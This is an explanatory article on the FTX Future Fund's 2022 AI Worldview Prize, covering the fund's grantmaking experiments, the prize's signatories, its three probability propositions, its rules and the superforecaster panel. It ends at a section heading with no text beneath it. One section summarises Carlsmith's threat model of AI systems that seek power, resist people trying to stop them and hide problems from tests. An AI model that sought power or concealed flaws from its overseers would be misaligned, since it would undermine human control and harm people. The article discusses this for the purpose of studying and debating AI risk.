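# The FTX Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize: who launched it, why, and how it was received

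## The Future Fund and the people who launched the prize

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund, the part of the FTX Foundation that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects, announced the AI Worldview Prize. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for published arguments that would change its beliefs about when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Nobody received the money, because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund, then added a note at the top of the announcement telling entrants that payment now looked very unlikely. In March 2023 Schukraft and Favaloro, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), called the competition "now-defunct" and opened a smaller successor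 at another grantmaker, Open Philanthropy.

### The fund and its money

The fund opened on 28 February 2022 with a team of four and announced the prize seven months later. In its launch post, the FTX Future Fund (2022) named Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as the foundation's main donor, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as other major contributors. Bankman-Fried had decided at 20 to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to give it away. The idea comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The fund found many of its grantees in the same movement.

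Goldman, in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (2025), describes the Future Fund's money as essentially looted from FTX account holders, but adds that there is no evidence that anyone working at the fund knew this or did anything illegal.

None of that was public in February 2022. The team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion. It particularly wanted to fund projects that might grow enough to usefully spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself.

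The items on this list reflect longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, the people still to be born may vastly outnumber everyone now alive, and that their lives count for as much as anyone's. Slightly reducing the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, could therefore do more good than a great deal of help for people living today. Longtermists call the danger of such a catastrophe an existential risk. Many critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that anyone can reliably foresee or steer events so far ahead.

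One reader of the launch post asked why the fund spoke only of humanity and left out animals. The staff answered that animals mattered morally to them too, but they thought they could benefit both mainly by influencing the course of human history. Another reader found economic growth an odd choice, since EA funders had usually preferred to work on specific dangers. The staff replied that their interest in neglected existential risks, such as AI and biological threats, was more robust, and that they disagreed among themselves about how to rank the areas.

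### Testing ways to give money away

The team's primary goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". A handful of people cannot carefully read enough proposals to spend a billion dollars a year, so the fund needed methods that would still work as its budget grew. Most of its first experiments therefore relied on outsiders to find good projects. The team would continue or expand a method that worked, and try something entirely different after a clear failure. If the decentralized methods failed as a group, it expected to start more projects itself.

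By mid-June 2022 the team had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022), already more than its minimum for the year.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Of these, in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |
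| All | 262 | about $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

(The team rounded its figures, so the parts do not quite add up to the totals. It also put the open call at $27 million elsewhere in the same update.)

AI received more grants than any other area but only about 15% of the money. Biological risk got $30 million from 30 grants, and effective altruism got $34 million from 61. The average AI grant was roughly $260,000, compared with $1 million in biological risk. Outside regrantors had picked 60 of the 76 AI grants, and the fund's own staff had originated one. The AI category leaves out $2 million that staff gave to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI risk. Even so, the fund had not yet put much money into AI on its own initiative, though in September it would call AI one of its top priorities.

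The team liked regranting best of its funding methods. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial and gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, from which they could recommend grants. Several dozen others could recommend grants without a budget. The staff screened each proposal mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

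Two of the regrants were directly relevant to the prize's later questions. One provided up to $250,000 for the research group AI Impacts to repeat a 2016 survey of AI experts on when AI would exceed human performance. The other put $2 million into a new forecasting centre, the Swift Centre. The staff reported that they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors found, and that regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. They thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor any special deference. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

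The team was less pleased with the open call. It ran for three weeks, drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants, an acceptance rate of 4%. The staff had hoped for new projects from technology founders who had perhaps read a book on existential risk but had no ties to the field, but few came forward. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the EA community. The request for projects that could grow enormously also did not work as intended, because applicants asked for enormous sums at the outset, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars. The process took about twice as long as planned, and the staff spent much of that time debating borderline cases.

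One reader of the update doubted that the disappointing turnout proved much, because three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to hear of the fund, form an idea and write it up. That seems right, and it makes the small number of outside applicants weaker evidence that open calls do not reach outsiders.

The team learned the least from the 25 staff-led grants, which took the largest share of the money. They included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which makes longtermist grants of its own, about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a $10 million investment in a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. The staff saw no reason to revise their expectations, which were that these grants would be good, that other funders would have made most of the best ones anyway, and that staff-led grantmaking would not grow very far.

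Some smaller experiments failed more clearly. The fund had run a competition for project ideas and set up public forms where anyone could recommend a grant or prize, or express interest in working with the fund. All of these produced less useful information than the team had hoped, and it closed the forms.

The verdicts on these tests were the staff's own impressions, formed within four months, when hardly any grantee could have shown results. The team estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. A reader asked whether that figure counted the hours of the regrantors, who were doing work that staff would otherwise have done. Another reader suggested approving some grants at random so that the fund could later compare the projects it had backed with similar ones it had not. The team had taken a small step in this direction by partly randomizing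 who took part in which version of the regranting program. It also promised a more thorough estimate of cost-effectiveness later in the year.

The June update named two further "bold and decisive tests", one of prizes and one of recruiting founders for projects the fund wanted to see. The team had already drafted some prizes it might launch. The fund had also paid for two earlier contests that were not about its own beliefs. It put $900,000 into one for blogs about effective altruism and longtermism, and a regrant supplied $100,000 for a contest for criticism of EA.

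The staff did not explain in June why prizes were worth testing, but their complaints about the open call suggest part of the reason. They had found many applications vague, and said they were much more interested in first drafts and prototypes than in abstract descriptions of future work. A prize pays for work that already exists rather than for a plan. The poor results of the ideas competition were a reason to doubt prizes, since it had also been an open invitation to strangers to tell the fund something it did not know. In September the team said it was running the AI contest both to test prizes and to have its assumptions about AI challenged.

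### The five signatories

The FTX Future Fund's founding team of four and one later recruit signed *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. The same five people, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the resignation statement in November. The announcement does not describe how they divided the work, and the public record connects only some of them with particular work on the prize.

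Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill were on the founding team and appear in the announcement only as signatories. MacAskill, a philosopher and cofounder of effective altruism, was by far the best known of the five at the time. He had published *What We Owe the Future*, a book-length case for longtermism, in August 2022.

Leopold Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian, according to Goldman. As a student he helped found the university's EA chapter and wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell during an internship at the Global Priorities Institute. He had also reviewed a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, which the prize announcement cites. At the fund he helped set up regranting, which he and Beckstead announced in *The Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) on the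 day the fund opened, with a first group of 21 regrantors. His part in the prize, beyond signing the announcement, is undocumented.

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and lost his job there in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that human-level AI was much closer than most people realized, and started a hedge fund of the same name to invest on that view. Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that the fund's portfolio fell 67% in July 2026 and that it sold most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel, though it was still up 80% for the year. By November the fund managed over $10 billion, mostly in private investments, and Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

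Avital Balwit joined the fund shortly before the June update. She had earlier replied to the philosopher Émile Torres's essays attacking longtermism, writing for people outside the movement who had asked her about them. When Torres answered, she posted a link so that readers could judge for themselves. She had also defended a contest that offered up to five bloggers $100,000 each. She passed on the organizers' calculation that, with a hundred entrants, the average entrant could expect about $5,000 for a year of part-time work.

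Three entries to the AI Worldview Prize were posted from Balwit's account on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They were almost certainly other people's work, because the rules barred the contest's organizers from winning and the fund had promised to post entries submitted through its form. By October 2025 Balwit was chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

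Of the signatories, Beckstead has the clearest role in the prize. He came to the fund from Open Philanthropy, where he had long experience choosing grants. According to the EA Forum's reference page *Nick Beckstead*, one of his early works is often credited as an important contribution to longtermism. In 2014 he and the philosopher Toby Ord wrote a chapter on managing existential risk from new technologies for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

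Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, supplied the probabilities that entrants tried to change. According to a footnote, the announcement's probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI and for a catastrophe resulting from it were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its donors. He explained his reasoning in the first person, took questions in the comments, and within hours of the launch asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. The Future Fund kept the final say over every prize.

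## Why the fund offered the prize and what it believed about AI

The Future Fund's team thought AI was more likely than anything else to dramatically change the course of humanity this century. It thought advanced AI might automate scientific discovery and push economic growth well above 10% a year, which could help end poverty and disease. It also worried that people might lose control of AI systems that pursue power in unintended ways, or that a few people with the best AI might gain enormous power and misuse it. How much money to spend on reducing these dangers depended on several hard judgment calls, which the team thought outsiders had not examined closely enough.

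### The two reasons

Beckstead and the other signatories wanted outsiders to challenge the fund's assumptions, and they listed three ways those assumptions might be wrong. Concern about AI might be "a misguided sideshow", AI might deserve even more attention than the fund gave it, or the fund might be broadly right about AI but working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of the three was true, and said that finding out which would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

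The fund also wanted to test prizes as a way of giving, as part of its wider tests of funding methods. It would become much more confident in prizes if the contest produced arguments that changed the fund's priorities, and might become less confident if it did not, depending on how the contest went.

The team also hoped to test critics' claim that speculation about AI is foolish and that experts could easily explain why but can't be bothered to. A large prize would give those experts a reason to respond. A convincing refutation would have shown that the critics were right, but silence would have been harder to interpret, because experts might also have lacked the time or doubted that the fund would listen.

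### The three propositions

The team turned its beliefs into three propositions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), each with a probability:

- If AGI is developed by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI: 15%.
- AGI will be developed by 1 January 2043: 20%.
- AGI will be developed by 1 January 2100: 60%.

The team wrote the 15% as P(misalignment x-risk|AGI), the probability of existential risk from misalignment, given AGI. "Misalignment" refers to AI with objectives that its makers did not intend. None of the propositions covers the danger of a few people using AI to seize power. When a reader pointed out that the contest had no prize for showing that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem, Beckstead replied that the team had started with questions it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

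To define AGI, the team described a world in which computer programs can do any job a human can for $25 an hour or less. Different programs could do different jobs, and some companies would have only AI managers and AI workers. For the contest, AGI has arrived when AI systems cause a transformation as profound as the one that would follow in that world.

The definition therefore depends on AI's effect on the world. AI could meet it without taking over every job. For example, people might still provide emotional support. Software that could do every job would not meet it if hardly anyone used the software. The team thought AI that could automate scientific and technological progress would probably be enough.

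The fund also counted AI that caused human extinction as AGI, even if economic growth never rose. Otherwise, the 15% would have left out a disaster it was meant to cover, in which an AI killed everyone before it transformed the economy. When a reader asked about a person who uses AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity, Beckstead said he would not count that as AGI. He would probably count an AI that formed the intention itself and then developed and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet do all human work.

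The percentages are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief expressed as betting odds a person would consider fair. At 20%, Beckstead would have been about equally willing to take either side of a bet that cost $1 and returned $5 if AGI arrived by 2043. One reader objected that nobody can collect on a bet about human extinction, and Beckstead agreed that the odds should be read roughly as those of an observer outside the world. He also said that the numbers were his own, not the team's, and did not come from detailed models that evidence had confirmed.

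### The 15% risk

For the risk from AGI, Beckstead relied mainly on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead had previously worked. Carlsmith broke the case for concern into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power and to resist people who tried to stop it, because power is useful for almost any goal.

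| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
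| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had the most doubt about premises 3 and 5. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and he thought training against power-seeking might help a lot with that. He also expected tests to reveal many problems before release, unless the systems hid them. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control. People might well respond in time, though he was not confident that they would.

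Carlsmith's total of about 5% allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Beckstead's proposition assumes that AGI arrives, so a comparable figure has to leave out that possibility. Dividing 5.1% by the remaining 65% gives about 8%. Beckstead did not publish this rough conversion, which treats APS systems and the fund's AGI as the same thing. Carlsmith defined APS systems by their abilities, whereas the fund defined AGI by its effects.

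Beckstead called Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable" but thought the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. Beckstead's own figure of 15% is nearly twice the converted one. He did not publish probabilities for the six premises, but fairly small changes to Carlsmith's would produce 15%, such as raising premise 3 to 60% and premise 5 to 50%.

Carlsmith himself gave reasons for a higher estimate. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two to his total because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. He also counted only catastrophes that happen by 2070, whereas the fund's proposition sets a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe.

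By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. A reader of the prize announcement divided this by the same 65% for the first premise and concluded that Carlsmith's estimate of the risk given AGI was now above 15%, at least as high as Beckstead's. This holds only if Carlsmith had not changed his probability for the first premise. He had published only the new total, and part of the increase may have come from expecting APS systems sooner.

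All these figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it. Carlsmith thanked Beckstead for guidance and support throughout the work, so Beckstead was not an outside reader of the report either. This made criticism from outsiders more valuable to the fund. Beckstead said he would probably change his mind if someone convinced him that Carlsmith's premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities.

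### The timing of AGI

Beckstead started from the belief that computers will eventually be able to do whatever brains can do. He then reached the 20% and the 60% by combining several rough ways of estimating when that will happen.

One was a calculation by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, that ignores almost everything known about how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much work and computing power has gone into the field, and that AGI has not yet arrived. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

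Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple answer. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 64 years without AGI, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. He looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build and chose 1 in 300 for the first year instead, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

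The figure rises if each "try" is a set amount of research or computing power instead of a year, because both were growing fast. Davidson averaged these versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

Beckstead thought Davidson's report was the best version of an approach he had long found natural, and he had prompted Davidson to begin the work. In a comment on Beckstead's announcement, a reader quoted the economist Robin Hanson's review of the report. Hanson feared that such a simple model would be least reliable for the earliest dates, which were the dates Beckstead cited it for.

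Davidson's method gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, a third of Beckstead's 60%, so most of Beckstead's estimate must come from his other considerations, above all his view that hardware and algorithms would probably keep improving for decades. He was less sure that this would continue late into the century. He also expected hardware to approach its limits eventually, and thought that if people were ever going to develop AGI, they would probably have done so by then.

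How soon that happens depends on how much computing power AGI needs. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had tried to estimate this in a 2020 draft report, using the human brain as a guide. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the draft, she asked how much computation it would take to train an AI model with effects at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution.

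Her lowest estimate, about 10^28 arithmetic operations, was based on the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Her highest, about 10^41, was based on all the computation nervous systems have performed during evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, from about 10^32 to 10^37. For comparison, Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM, a large language model from 2022.

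Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. The estimated probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Beckstead was extremely uncertain about how much computation AGI would require. His range ran from roughly what a brain uses to a few powers of ten below evolution's total, and he considered each power of ten in that range equally likely. If the computation available to developers grows by the same factor every year, they cover an equal part of the range each year, so AGI is about equally likely to arrive in any of those years. If growth slows, they cover less of the range each year and the yearly chance falls.

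Beckstead expected such a slowdown. He also thought that each year without AGI would be a small sign that it was harder to build than it had seemed. Progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years. But none of the arguments he had seen for such an early date had moved him far from his other estimates.

Together these views gave him a yearly chance of AGI about twice as high in 2022 as in 2100. He did not publish yearly figures, but a simple calculation gives one possible version. If the chance falls in a straight line to half its starting value and adds up to 60% by 2100, it starts at slightly over 1% a year and ends at about 0.5%. The total reaches about 20% by 2043, which matches his stated belief, about 41% by the start of 2070, and 50% in the early 2080s.

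The remaining 40% is the chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never. The possible reasons Beckstead mentioned were too little data or computing power, long stagnation, and difficulties he had not thought of.

Multiplying the 41% by Beckstead's 15% gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to a catastrophe, which is close to Carlsmith's original 5%. Beckstead thought AGI was nearly twice as dangerous as Carlsmith's figures imply but less likely to arrive by 2070 (41%, against Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems), and these differences largely cancel out.

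Beckstead also had longer timelines than Cotra. The same straight line gives about 26% by 2050, against Cotra's 47%. The month before the prize opened, Cotra (2022) shortened her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moving her even-odds date from 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability for 2050 to 60%, a level Beckstead's forecast reached half a century later.

Cotra's main reason for shortening her forecast was that AI might not need to automate all of science at first. If it could do most of the work of AI research, it could speed up the development of AI that does the rest. One reader replied that much AI research is limited by computing power, so automating the researchers might speed it up less than she thought. Beckstead noted that she had shortened her forecast but did not discuss her new reasons.

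The fund held these beliefs in September 2022, and some of the estimates behind them have since proved to understate the pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with good forecasts of spending and hardware prices. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Faster progress in algorithms makes AGI affordable sooner, and Beckstead's dates were already later than hers.

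Forecasters now have more direct evidence. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports slightly shorter timelines than before and somewhat more confidence in them. Its model uses measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. That milestone is much less demanding than AGI as the fund defined it, so the forecast cannot be compared directly with Beckstead's 20% probability of AGI by 2043.

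## How entries were to be paid and judged

To win one of the largest prizes, an entrant had to change one of the three probabilities the fund had invited people to challenge, and the fund itself would decide whether it had changed and by how much. An entry that argued for a 1% risk of catastrophe would win no large prize if it only moved Beckstead's estimate from 15% to 14%.

### Submitting an entry

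The contest ran from 23 September to 23 December 2022, and only original work published after the announcement could win. Entrants could post their work on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, a more technical site about AI safety, and tag it "Future Fund worldview prize". They could also publish it elsewhere and notify the fund through its form. Employees of the FTX Foundation could not win. Coauthors would split a prize equally unless they asked for a different division.

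Beckstead settled some smaller points in the comments under the announcement. A person could enter more than once on different topics. Anyone who wrote a series had to name one post as the official entry and link the others from it. Early entries had no formal advantage, though he thought discussion in the comments could make a case more convincing. The FTX Future Fund kept the right to change the rules until 7 October. After that, it would only clarify them where they were unclear or had "wacky unintended results".

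The fund also would not reward any entry, however persuasive, if it thought publishing it had done more harm than good. Its main concern was concrete proposals for building AGI. It told worried entrants to write a draft and ask the forum's moderators for advice before publishing. Anyone who felt strongly that an analysis should stay secret could send it privately through a separate form.

Beckstead was not satisfied with these arrangements. In a comment apparently written around the launch, listed on the EA Forum page *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that there was no good process for having a sensible person check a possibly dangerous text before publication. A reader who worked in information security replied that nobody knows how to reliably protect a secret that a powerful state badly wants. For less valuable secrets, the reader suggested using a spare phone only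 for encrypted mail and messages.

Grant Fleming, another commenter, thought the rule would exclude one of the better arguments for a late arrival of AGI, which is that today's methods lack some critical component that researchers are ignoring or have given up on. An entrant can hardly make that case without naming the component, and naming it might help someone build AGI. The private form partly solved this problem, but a private entry could not attract the public attention that the fund planned to use to find good work. The rule also made it harder to argue that AGI would arrive soon, since the most convincing evidence would be a workable plan for building it.

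### How the fund would choose what to read

The fund did not promise to read every entry. It expected a typical winner to publish an argument that attracted a lot of praise or that a trusted person passed on to the staff. The staff would then study it closely, probably talk to the author, and change their minds. The fund would not explain why it had ignored or rejected a particular entry, and nobody could appeal.

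Forum votes were therefore important, and they were spread very unevenly. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), a list of posts with the contest tag, contains 43 entries. Five have scores above 130, the rest have 26 or less, and 17 are below zero. (The scores include votes cast after the contest, and a few of the posts fall outside its dates.) Several of the posts below zero argue that AGI is very unlikely in the coming decades. But the highest-scoring post, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is also sceptical, and it scored 373. Readers were evidently willing to vote for a sceptic, at least one who was already well known on the site.

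The fund described what it found persuasive but did not require entrants to follow these preferences. It liked arguments that stated their premises clearly, moved logically from them to the conclusion, gave explicit probabilities, and described opposing views fairly. It disliked appeals to authority, but thought a small group of technical experts might persuade it if they reached very different conclusions and explained the errors in the arguments it had cited.

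Beckstead also clarified that his dates for AGI already allowed for wars, regulation and deliberate delay, so an entrant could argue that any of these would hold AGI back. The 15% probability included a future that is wonderful by today's standards but achieves less than 1% of what humanity could have achieved. It excluded a future that goes badly because an AI faithfully serves someone with bad values, such as a person who gives no weight to animal suffering.

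The fund judged the contest itself because it wanted to improve its own probabilities, and it did not ask anyone else to treat its verdicts as authoritative. One reader worried that a weak argument for a big change might beat a strong argument for a small one. Beckstead answered that an argument's soundness would affect how much it changed his mind.

### The prizes

| Prize | What an entry had to do |
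|---|---|
| $1.5 million | Move the probability of catastrophe given AGI, or of AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75% |
| $500,000 | Move the probability of catastrophe given AGI from 15% to 7% or 35%, of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10% or 45%, or of AGI by 2100 from 60% to 30% |
| $200,000 | Become the new standard reference on one of the three questions |
| $200,000 | Become the standard critique of the fund's position on one of them |
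| $50,000 | Be one of the three entries that most informed the fund's overall view |
| $15,000 | Be one of the next three to ten most promising entries |

The fund could award intermediate amounts for intermediate changes in probability. It would give at most one prize in each of the $500,000 and $1.5 million categories, to the most convincing entry. If several entries together moved a probability far enough, the fund could divide the credit among them. If one person's research moved several probabilities, the fund could pay only the largest prize earned.

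The fund promised to award three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, a total of $195,000, even if nobody changed its mind. However, it could award fewer of these six prizes if entrants won larger ones.

Someone who agreed with the fund could not win a prize for changing its beliefs. The fund acknowledged that this rule might encourage people to disagree with it, but saw no way to avoid that because it wanted information that would change its decisions. People with similar views could still compete for the $200,000 standard-reference prize. The fund's examples of past work that would have qualified included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the reports by Carlsmith and Cotra. These are long, and the fund said it would rather reward something brief. If an entry updated an earlier work, the new material had to deserve the prize by itself.

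The fund said it reserved the biggest prizes for large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its grants and be easier to recognize. The team also thought that few people aimed for changes of this size and that the potential benefit was greater.

### How strong an argument had to be

Moving from 15% to the 7% threshold takes evidence of a different strength than moving from 15% to the 35% threshold, and the two are easier to compare as odds than as percentages. The odds of a proposition are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 15% probability means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the proposition is true as if it is false doubles the odds, which would raise a 15% probability to 26%.

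The next table gives the factor by which an entry had to divide (÷) or multiply (×) the fund's odds.

| Question | Start | $500,000, downward | $500,000, upward | $1.5 million, downward | $1.5 million, upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe given AGI | 15% | 7% (÷ 2.3) | 35% (× 3.1) | 3% (÷ 5.7) | 75% (× 17) |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% (÷ 2.3) | 45% (× 3.3) | 3% (÷ 8.1) | 75% (× 12) |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% (÷ 3.5) | none | none | none |

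Entrants who thought the fund was too worried needed weaker evidence than those who thought it was not worried enough. The difference was modest for the $500,000 prizes but large for the $1.5 million prize on the risk of catastrophe. Four independent arguments that each doubled the odds would have raised Beckstead's estimate of that risk from 15% to 74%, just short of the upper threshold. An upper threshold of about 50% would have required evidence as strong as the lower one did. Sceptics needed weaker evidence to win $1.5 million on the risk of catastrophe than on AGI by 2043, while the reverse was true for those who thought the fund too optimistic.

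Beckstead should also have expected the lower thresholds to be easier to reach. A consistent person cannot expect future arguments to raise their probability on average, because that would be a reason to raise it now. If he had known that his 15% would end up at either 3% or 75%, he would have had to give 3% an 83% chance for the average to stay at 15%.

This doesn't show that the fund wanted sceptics to win. It said the $500,000 thresholds were positions that would significantly change its thinking. Each is about half the starting probability or a little more than double it. Those would be natural thresholds for a grantmaker, since halving a risk roughly halves the value of reducing it. This would also explain why the 2100 question has no upper threshold, since a 60% probability cannot double.

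The 2100 question had no $1.5 million prize of its own, but an argument that AGI is almost impossible this century could still have won that much, because it would also have lowered the probability of AGI by 2043 to below 3%.

Trevor Klee, a blogger who hoped to spend any winnings on his pharmaceutical work or his rent, tried for that prize with a different argument. In *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, he predicted that an AI accident would turn the public against the technology, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had turned people against nuclear power in 1979. American regulators then authorized no new reactors until 2012. Klee thought a similar reaction could delay AGI by decades, and that the fund should therefore lower its probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%.

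In the comments on Klee's blog, an FTX Foundation employee who did not work for the Future Fund calculated how certain the argument had to be. If such an accident is 95% likely to happen before AGI, and 95% likely to delay AGI past 2043 if it happens, it rules out about 90% of the cases in which AGI would have arrived by then. That lowers Beckstead's probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to about 2%. If he had already allowed for some chance of such an accident, even 95% for each step would not have been enough. With 71% for each step, the same calculation would have brought him to 10%, which would have won $500,000.

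Klee did not expect to win, because he did not understand how anyone could put an exact number on the arrival of AGI. He had studied geosciences, where researchers argue at length about models and assumptions before they give a probability of future warming. Beckstead replied that he wanted something more like "thoughtfully explaining your bets" than science. He compared it to valuing a fusion company with no revenue. An investor cannot prove what the company is worth, but still knows that some prices are low enough to buy and others high enough to sell.

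Klee then suggested paying 20 postdoctoral researchers to work on the problem for six months. Beckstead said he would organize this if he believed it could make AGI forecasts as rigorous as climate science, but he did not believe it could.

### The superforecaster panel

The fund realized that entrants might not trust it to judge fairly. It acknowledged in its announcement that they could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that this had been a mistake. It therefore asked Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

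The panel would independently review some entries with many votes or nominations. It would look for people who had won nothing but would have won if the superforecasters had run the contest, for example because their arguments had substantially changed the panel's probabilities. If the panel thought such a person deserved $500,000 or more, the fund would pay them at least $200,000, with at most one such award for each of the three questions. The panel could also recommend extra awards of the smaller prizes.

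The panel was a limited check because it could add winners but not remove any, and it would probably never see an entry that nobody had noticed. If the panel thought an entry deserved $1.5 million, the entrant could count on only $200,000, and only if the fund, which had the final say, kept its promise.

Beckstead and the other signatories acknowledged that superforecasters had proved their skill only on nearer-term events. They thought of the panel as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people". Results from a 2022 tournament support their caution about the superforecasters' skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI has since progressed faster on standard tests than participants expected. Superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance that Nick Bostrom would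 affirm by 2030 that AGI exists at 1%, while specialists had put it at 9%.

Another project suggests what such a panel would have believed at the outset. In 2022 the Future Fund initiated a review of Carlsmith's report by Good Judgment's superforecasters. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed, with a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, almost exactly what Beckstead's forecast implies, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if AGI arrived by then, at only 6%.

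That is below 7%, the level a sceptic had to move the fund to in order to win $500,000. A panel with these beliefs would have been sympathetic to an entrant who thought the fund too worried, though it could hardly have said that the entry had changed its mind. An entrant who thought the fund not worried enough would have had to multiply the panel's odds by more than eight to reach 35%, but the fund's odds by only three.

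A panel drawn from elsewhere might have started with quite different beliefs. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group whose members have strong forecasting records and include a few superforecasters, put the chance of AGI arriving within 20 years at 32%, compared with Beckstead's 20%. Individual members' estimates ranged from 10% to 70%. The group describes itself as somewhat skewed towards effective altruism, so it would have done less to reassure entrants who distrusted the fund.

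## First reactions on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and what followed

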